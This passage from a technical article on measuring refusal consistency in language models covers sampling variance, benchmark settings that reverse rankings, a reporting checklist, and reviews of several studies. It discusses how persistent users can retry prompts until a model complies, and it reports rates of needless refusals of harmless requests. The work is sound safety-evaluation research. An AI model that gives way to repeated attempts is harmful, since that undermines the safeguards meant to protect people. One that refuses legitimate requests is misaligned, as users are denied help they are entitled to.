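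The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If two models each have the variances in the budget example, then with one sample per prompt, the randomness of their responses contributes 0.018 + 0.018 = 0.036 to the variance of the difference. Variation between prompts contributes 2 × 0.072 × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' refusal probabilities. The two contributions are equal when ρ is 0.75. With 100 prompts and a ρ of 0.9, going from one sample per prompt to five cuts the standard error of the difference from 2.2 points to 1.5. With a ρ of 0.3, it falls only from 3.7 to 3.3. Repeated sampling is therefore most useful for comparing closely related models, such as two versions of one model.

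Wang's evidence comes only from tests of correctness, and Wang says the results may not apply to other evaluations. The results also depend on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, randomness dominated at a temperature of 0.8, while the choice of questions dominated at 0.2. The advice also assumes a fixed set of questions. If new prompts take no more resources than repeats, adding new prompts still reduces the uncertainty in the average difference faster.

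Messing analysed an average safety rating, not a difference between models. Three judges used several wordings of the instructions to rate 141 responses by four models to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Each item was a fixed prompt and response, so a repeat appears to be another judgement of the same text rather than a new response from the model. If so, the 0.5% figure does not measure how much a model's decisions vary.

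It is also a share of the variance of the final average. Random variation in single judgements was large for individual items but nearly vanished in an average over hundreds of ratings. A judge's general strictness affects every item it rates, so the variance it causes can be reduced only by adding judges, not items. With three judges and three wordings, Messing projects a standard error 49% smaller than with one of each, using nine times as many ratings. Adding two more wordings and running everything eight times would gain only another 5%, using 120 times as many ratings as the original design.

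The two results are compatible. Wang's shows when repeats make a comparison between models more precise, and Messing's shows that repeats can't reveal how much a score depends on the judge, however many there are. If one judge labels both models' responses, its general strictness largely cancels out of the comparison, but any tendency to judge one model's style more harshly remains. Messing's analysis doesn't measure that tendency.

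Even given both papers' results, a consistency study needs repeats, because it measures the variation between repeats. Messing's result means that an interval based on prompts alone is too narrow. Larsen's interval for Llama's flip rate is 24.4% to 30.3% with Claude as the judge, but his other judge gave 32%, which is outside that interval. An evaluator who has labels from a second judge should report both results side by side.

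### Settings that reverse a ranking

How an evaluator runs a benchmark can also change which model ranks higher. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B on five benchmarks, including XSTest. It varied the prompt template, the temperature, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. This gave 48 configurations for XSTest, all with the same 295 prompts.

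Every possible ranking of the three models on XSTest appeared under at least one configuration. The pair whose order changed most often was ranked one way in 34 of the 48 configurations and the other way in 14. When Li and colleagues kept only the settings with the best precedent in existing benchmarks and software, five of the six rankings still appeared. The sixth depended on sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

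These counts include reversals based on any difference in score, however small, so some may be near ties that changed order by chance. The models are also small, and the result may not hold for larger ones. Still, it shows that "model A refuses less than model B" can be true under one reasonable set-up and false under another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which covers six models and 62,808 observations, reports that safety rankings also reverse from one benchmark to another.

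Scores on the same benchmark may also not be comparable, because different software packages can implement it differently. Li and colleagues ran the same model with nominally the same settings in three popular packages, and its scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, spanned 21.7 points. The packages scored different things, such as the probability of a full answer in one and the probability of a single letter in another.

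As a precaution, evaluators can repeat a comparison with at least one other reasonable prompt template. If the models' order changes, they should report that the ranking depends on the template rather than average the two results.

### What current software and reports do with repeats

Inspect can run each prompt several times. It calls a prompt a "sample" and each repeat an "epoch". A rule called a "reducer" combines the repeats into one score per prompt. According to UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, Inspect averages over the repeats first and then over the prompts by default.

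This order suits the refusal rate because it weights every prompt equally and bases the standard error on prompts. The overall average doesn't show how consistently the model refuses, but if there are only two labels, the evaluator can convert each prompt's score back into counts and calculate pairwise disagreement from them. The counts can't be recovered if partial answers score 0.5, because ten partial answers then have the same average as five refusals and five full answers.

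UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes another reducer, pass_at_5, which estimates the chance of at least one success in five tries. If compliance counts as success, this is the chance that a user who tries five times gets an answer. An evaluator can request several reducers in one run and so get both pass_at_5 and the average from the same responses.

The LM Evaluation Harness, another widely used package, scores only the first repeat of a task unless the user chooses another reducer, according to its *scoring and metrics* documentation. This default could easily mislead, because someone who generates 20 samples per prompt without changing it will get a one-sample result.

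Published results often lack the right confidence interval. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the effects of prompt wording and temperature. In the GPT-5 system card, the safety report published with that model in August 2025, OpenAI based its intervals on repeated attempts at the same problems and acknowledged that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Such intervals apply only to the problems tested. OpenAI has released several models since and may have changed its method. Even a correct interval for the average would not show whether a model fails on the same prompts every time.

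The published intervals on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, reflect only reruns of the same tasks. They separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. Messing's intervals also allow for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, and they separate none of these pairs.

Official guidance is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, until the end of March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft suggests publishing results for individual test items but treats the number of repeats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment asks NIST to recommend reporting how much each task's result varies between runs. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an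 international network of government AI institutes, excludes refusal testing from its scope.

### A reporting checklist

1. **Prompts.** Give their source and number, and report harmful, borderline and harmless prompts separately. State whether the intervals apply to this list or to similar prompts in general.

2. **Samples and temperature.** Give N per prompt at each temperature, and keep the results for different temperatures apart.

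3. **Stack.** Publish the full record of the model, serving software, hardware and generation settings. For a hosted model, give the version and the dates of the run.

4. **Labels and judge.** Print the definitions and the judge prompt, name the judge's version, and give the main results under both treatments of partial answers.

5. **Judge error.** Report how many labels changed when the judge saw the same responses again, and what human reviewers found.

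6. **Main scores.** Report the refusal rate, pairwise disagreement and kappa together.

7. **Flip rate.** Always print N beside it.

8. **Direction of flips.** Separate prompts that the model usually refuses but sometimes answers from those it usually answers but sometimes refuses. In a comparison of two conditions, count the changes each way. Kadadekar recommends this even when the overall effect is null. If both directions were equally likely and the flips were independent, a split as uneven as the 28 to 3 in the study of batch contents would occur about once in 200,000 studies.

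9. **Intervals.** Use the prompt as the unit, and for two models report the paired difference with its own interval.

10. **Raw counts.** Publish the number of responses with each label for every prompt. This doesn't require publishing any harmful text, since an identifier can stand in for the prompt.

### A sample report

The figures below are invented, but they are consistent with each other. In the main results, partial answers count as compliance.

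| Item | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts | 400 harmful requests from public benchmarks, without jailbreaks |
| Samples | 5 per prompt at temperature 1.0, each with its own seed |
| Stack | Model E, 8 billion parameters; vLLM 0.19.1 with standard kernels on one H100; batch size 32; top-p 1.0; limit of 1,024 tokens; no system prompt |
| Judge | Judge F, fixed version, temperature 0; three labels, definitions attached |
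| Judge error | 3 of 500 labels changed on a second judgement (0.6%) |
| Labels | 1,786 refusals, 56 partial answers, 158 full answers |
| Refusal rate | 89.3% (95% interval 86.6% to 92.0%) |
| Pairwise disagreement | 4.3% (2.9% to 5.7%); 3.7% after correction for random judge error |
| Kappa | 0.77 (0.70 to 0.85) |
| Flip rate, N = 5 | 9.0% (6.6% to 12.2%) |
| Human review | Confirmed 31 of 36 flips; found 1 missed flip among 91 of the 364 other prompts; corrected flip rate 8.8% |
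| Direction | 24 flipped prompts mostly refused, 12 mostly answered |
| If partial answers count as refusals | Refusal rate 92.1%, flip rate 5.5% |

The full data file would list the counts for every prompt. A summary by number of refusals takes one more small table:

| Refusals out of 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 336 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 28 |

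A reader can recalculate every main score from these six numbers. They can also compare the results with those of a study that drew only three samples per prompt. Three samples picked at random from the five would contain a flip 60% of the time for the 22 prompts that split four to one, and 90% of the time for the 14 that split three to two. The flip rate at N = 3 would therefore be about 6.5%.

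## What published measurements have found

Several research teams have sampled several responses to each request, but they measured different things. Larsen counted prompts that flipped, and Broadwater counted failures. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much compliance scores varied. An older paper, *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), counted the queries for which five responses were either all refusals or all answers. The prompts, labels and judges also differed, so comparing the results takes some arithmetic.

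### Flips by model and temperature

The models in Larsen's study had pooled flip rates from 18.4% to 27.7%. The last column below covers only the five responses at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the responses using three labels.

| Model | Refusal rate | Mean SSI, 20 samples | Flip rate, 20 samples | Flip rate, 5 samples at temperature 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 0.965 | 18.4% | 4.9% |
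| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.944 | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 0.938 | 26.3% | 9.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.938 | 27.7% | 12.0% |

Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of prompts flipped within five samples at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1.0. Mean SSI fell from 0.977 to 0.942. Both temperatures used five samples per prompt, so sample size can't explain the change.

The increase varied by model. Llama was almost as steady as Gemma at temperature 0, but at 1.0 it flipped on 23.6% of prompts and Gemma on 12.6%. The two Qwen models flipped more often than Llama at temperature 0 but less often on average at 1.0, at about 20.7%, so a ranking made at one temperature may not hold at another. The judge errors described earlier account for some of the gap at temperature 0.

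More flips don't necessarily mean more harmful answers. In a December 2025 version of the study, full answers were least common at a temperature of 1.0, making up 3.0% of responses. Larsen suspected that responses at that temperature were less coherent and so failed to address the request.

Gemma was the most stable model and also refused least, which led Larsen to suggest in December that stability and caution might trade off. Four models are too few to show this. Even if the two were unrelated, the rankings would be exact opposites about one time in 12, allowing for the tie between the Qwen models. Gemma is also the largest of the four.

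### Differences between the versions

Larsen's study is a single-author preprint, and its figures have changed between versions. The December version gives a larger fall in mean SSI, from 0.951 at temperature 0 to 0.896 at temperature 1.0. Those values are hard to reconcile with the flip rates given alongside them, 9.5% and 19.6%.

Every prompt that doesn't flip has an SSI of 1. If 9.5% of prompts flip and the overall mean is 0.951, the flipped prompts must average about 0.48. With five samples, a flipped prompt can score only 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, and it scores 0.4 only if the responses split two, two and one across all three labels. More than half of the flipped prompts would have had to split that way to average 0.48. The revised figures imply an average of about 0.70 for flipped prompts at both temperatures, as a mixture of four-to-one and three-to-two splits would produce.

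The December version also attributes the 876 prompts to BeaverTails, another collection of harmful requests, while the revision names AdvBench and HarmBench. The December abstract gives 91.7% agreement between the two judges and a kappa of 0.744, but the body gives 89.0% and 0.62. It is best to quote the revision and identify it as such. The code and data are public, so other researchers can check the results.

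### How much of the instability concerns copyright

Larsen reports mean SSIs of 0.990 for self-harm and 0.568 for copyright, but doesn't say which model or judge these figures come from. They can't be averages over all four models. The 112 copyright prompts make up 12.8% of the set. If they averaged 0.568 and every other prompt scored a perfect 1, the overall mean would be 0.945, which is below the actual four-model mean of 0.946.

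The topic figures fit better with Llama's responses as labelled by the Llama 70B judge, which had an overall mean of 0.925. If they describe those responses, copyright requests would account for nearly three quarters of the shortfall from perfect stability.

These requests are for material such as song lyrics and book passages, and a model can easily comply in part by quoting some of the text with a disclaimer. The headline rate may reflect how models handle lyrics more than how they handle requests about weapons or poisons, so it doesn't show that a quarter of those requests flip.

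In the December version, Larsen also tried to predict unstable prompts from their wording, using features such as word length and the number of sensitive terms. The classifier scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompts with several sentences tended to be less stable (a correlation of −0.21 with SSI). The classifier may partly have learned to recognise copyright requests, so these results don't show that longer requests are less stable in general.

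### How many tries an answer takes

Larsen also estimated how many tries a persistent user would need to get a full answer. Of 3,504 pairs of a prompt and a model, 454 (13%) produced at least one full answer in 20 responses. He calculated the average number of tries for each of those 454 pairs. The median was two, and 69% of the pairs needed five or fewer. He concludes that inconsistency creates an opening for attackers "even for prompts that usually refuse".

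The median doesn't support that conclusion, because a pair that needs two tries on average gave a full answer in half of its responses, so the model wasn't usually refusing. The 454 pairs can be divided further using the flip rates under the different treatments of partial answers. About 55 got a full answer all 20 times, about 250 got a mixture of partial and full answers but never an outright refusal, and only about 150, a third of the total, got both a refusal and a full answer.

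Retrying is a real risk for those 150 pairs. For most of the others, the first response would already have given the user some of what they asked for, and the main problem is weak refusal training.

### Broadwater's failure rates

Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark that groups risks by the regulations and policies that cover them. There were five prompts from each of 18 categories, including fraud, privacy violations and weapons. At temperature 0, Broadwater collected 100 responses to each prompt.

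GPT-4o mini labelled each response as safe and coherent, harmful, a non-refusal, gibberish, or a mixture of gibberish and harm. Every label except "safe and coherent" counts as a failure. The non-refusal label covers any response to a harmful request that doesn't explicitly decline, even one that changes the subject and gives no dangerous detail. Larsen's definition counts steering the user towards safety as a refusal, so the same response could be a success in one study and a failure in the other.

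Broadwater shows how much the definition matters by comparing two of the models at temperature 0.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful responses only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful responses and non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| The same, plus gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma fails more often than GPT-OSS under every definition of failure, but the gap could be a factor of 2.5 or 11, depending on the definition. Most of Gemma's failures were non-refusals, while most of GPT-OSS's were gibberish.

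Before the main test, Broadwater calibrated the method by running Gemma 3N E4B on a separate set of prompts. The model failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. On the main set, it failed 19.5% of the time at temperature 0, so changing the prompts had a far larger effect than changing the temperature.

In the main test, the failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma changed little between temperatures of 0 and 0.8, while GPT-OSS's rate fell from about 8% to about 3%. Most of that drop came from a decline in gibberish responses, which counted as failures. Gibberish made up 6.1% of GPT-OSS's responses at temperature 0. Since all failures together came to only about 3% at 0.8, gibberish must have fallen by at least 3 points, and harmful answers may not have become any rarer.

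### What more samples can and can't reveal

Broadwater argues that tests with few samples hide differences between models. With three samples per prompt, Gemma and GPT-OSS had nearly equal safety scores (0.978 and 0.989), but with 100 samples their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%.

The number of samples can't explain this contrast, because it doesn't affect the expected average. The paper's scale gives 1 point for a safe response, 0.5 for a non-refusal and 0 for anything else. Applying this scale to the labels from the 100-sample test gives 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS, so the three-sample scores probably come from a different scoring method. Broadwater's companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps*, reports that three samples were enough to separate one model, which failed 31.9% of the time, from the other three, which failed 7% to 11% of the time.

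Neither paper reports a flip rate, but the average failure rate and the share of prompts with no failures together put limits on it. Neither figure is enough alone, because the average failure rate doesn't show whether the same prompts fail every time, and the share of prompts with no failures falls as N grows even if the model's behaviour stays the same. In the companion paper's three-sample test, 14.4% of responses failed, and 18.3% of prompt-model pairs had at least one failure. Those pairs failed in 2.36 of their three samples on average, so many of them failed every time. The flip rate is between about 6%, if each pair that flipped failed once, and about 12%, if each failed twice. Broadwater mentions prompts that alternate between refusal and compliance, but these limits suggest that they were a minority. The companion paper gives about 225 prompts instead of 90, so its results may not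 come from exactly the same data.

### Reasoning models: the chain of thought and the reply

Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of thought per prompt and five replies from each chain, which let them separate variation in the reasoning from variation in the reply. For this analysis, they added 500 borderline prompts to their main set of 1,946. A copy of GPT-OSS 20B scored each reply's compliance from 0 to 1.

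They then calculated two standard deviations for each prompt, one across all of its replies and one across only the replies that shared a chain of thought. The table gives the averages over all prompts.

| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and chain | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
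| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Fixing the chain of thought removed almost all of the variation in GPT-OSS and about half in the DeepSeek models. Some of this reduction would appear even if the chain had no effect, because a standard deviation from five replies tends to be smaller than one from 25. For example, a model might comply fully with a prompt 10% of the time and refuse otherwise, whatever its chain of thought says. Its expected standard deviation would be 0.28 across 25 replies but 0.17 across five, because a group of five often contains no compliance. This 38% reduction is the same as Qwen 3's.

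For scores of 0 or 1, this effect can produce a reduction of at most about 59%, so GPT-OSS's result is clearly real. The averages for the other three models are weaker evidence than they seem. Comparing variances, with the usual correction for small samples, would avoid the problem.

The effect is easier to see in individual prompts. One was a request for a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy. With GPT-OSS, two chains of thought led to average scores of 1.00 and 0.95 over ten replies each, and the other three led to 0 every time. If the replies didn't depend on the chain, they would almost never group like this. The researchers picked such prompts because they showed the pattern, so these examples don't indicate how common it is.

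The second level shows whether the variation enters in the reasoning or in the reply, so a developer knows which to work on. A design with one level can show only that the decision varies. Because the chain of thought almost determines GPT-OSS's decision, 25 replies from five chains provide little more information than five independent responses. Users get a new chain with every request, so a consistency test should generate a new one for every sample.

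The standard deviations describe scores, so they don't convert exactly into disagreement between refusal labels. If every score were 0 or 1, two replies to the same prompt would disagree between 9% and 21% of the time for the DeepSeek Llama model and between 0.4% and 4.5% for GPT-OSS. The ranges are wide because disagreement depends on the square of each prompt's standard deviation, and an average doesn't show how much the standard deviations vary across prompts.

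### Training a model to be more consistent

In 2024, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on example responses that each began with a special token, one for refusals and another for answers. The trained model produces one of these tokens before it writes anything else, so the decision whether to refuse is concentrated in that token. A developer can read the probability of the refusal token and set a threshold above which the model refuses.

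The researchers drew five responses to each of 1,379 queries from a model trained with the markers and from one trained without them. All five responses were of the same type for 87% of queries in the model trained with markers and 81% in the other, so the flip rates were 13% and 19%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points even without pairing the results by query, so the choice of queries is unlikely to explain the 6-point gap. Chance differences between training runs might explain it, because the experiment compared only one model of each kind.

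The result has limited bearing on safety. The model should refuse 1,000 of the queries, but only one of the five categories of refusal concerns harm. The others include questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and requests that the model lacks the means to fulfil. Models trained on these refusals declined 99.2% of the safety queries without the markers and 99.5% with them. Few responses to those queries could have flipped, so most of the improvement must have come from other queries.

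Responses also don't always match their markers. In one test, the judge labelled 29 of 1,048 responses that began with the refusal marker as answers, and 46 of 323 that began with the answer marker as refusals. Many of the 29 were replies to requests for the model's opinion, and contained a disclaimer that it had no opinions followed by a discussion of the topic. Setting a threshold would remove the random draw at the first token, so consistency would probably rise above 87%, but these mismatches would remain.

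Newer training methods may also affect consistency. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies in its chain of thought. GPT-OSS had the lowest variation of the four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, but it was also the largest and refused the most, so we can't tell whether the training method caused the low variation. To test this fairly, researchers would need to train the same base model with and without deliberative alignment. Larsen suggests two other experiments but ran neither. One would penalise inconsistent refusals during training. The other would compare models trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and constitutional AI, which uses a written set of principles.

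### The results side by side

The table covers the three projects whose results can be expressed as a flip rate. The row for Broadwater gives the calculated limits, and the rows for Jain and colleagues give 100% minus the published agreement.

| Study | Prompts | Samples per prompt | Temperature | Labels | Judge | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larsen | 876 harmful | 5 | 0 | 3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.8% |
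| Larsen | 876 harmful | 5 | 1.0 | 3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19.4% |
| Larsen | 876 harmful | 20 | 0 to 1.0, pooled | 3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.9% |
| Larsen | 876 harmful | 20 | 0 to 1.0, pooled | 2 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11.4% or 17.8% |
| Broadwater | AIR-BENCH risk categories | 3 | 0 | 2 (failure or not) | GPT-4o mini | 6% to 12% |
| Jain and colleagues, with markers | 1,379, mostly not about safety | 5 | Model's default | 2 | Llama 3.1 70B | 13% |
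| Jain and colleagues, without markers | 1,379, mostly not about safety | 5 | Model's default | 2 | Llama 3.1 70B | 19% |

At temperature 0, Larsen's flip rate of 7.8% falls within Broadwater's range of 6% to 12%. The match is looser than it looks, because Broadwater's three samples and two labels give a prompt fewer chances to flip than Larsen's five samples and three labels. Under Larsen's settings, Broadwater's models would probably have flipped more often. The similarity between 19.4% and 19% is a coincidence, since the two sets of queries have little in common.

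### Frontier models, harmless requests and agents

No model in these four projects is newer than 2025, and all but GPT-4o have about 20 billion parameters or fewer, so the results can't show whether the largest current models refuse more consistently. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested no frontier proprietary models, and they warn that results from distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model's output, may not transfer to models trained in other ways. Kher and colleagues did test a proprietary model, GPT-4o mini, as described earlier, but it is also small and old.

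These studies have paid less attention to harmless requests than to harmful ones. Jain and colleagues included 379 queries that a model should answer. When the training data contained some queries of this kind, the model wrongly refused 18.2% of them without the markers and 13.3% with them. The consistency figures combine these queries with the other 1,000, so the figures don't show how often two people with the same legitimate question would get different decisions. Yamaguchi and colleagues used prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals, but their averages combine these with harmful prompts.

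All four projects tested single requests, not agents that use tools over many steps. Broadwater lists agents as future work and expects that the effects of repeated sampling may compound over a long task. This could raise or lower the chance that a harmful task succeeds. If a model complies with a harmful step 10% of the time, an agent that tries the step five times has a 41% chance of completing it, but an agent that must complete five such steps without retries has a 0.001% chance of completing them all. Both figures assume independent decisions. An agent's earlier steps usually remain in the text the model reads, so a model that has refused or complied once can become more likely to do the same again.
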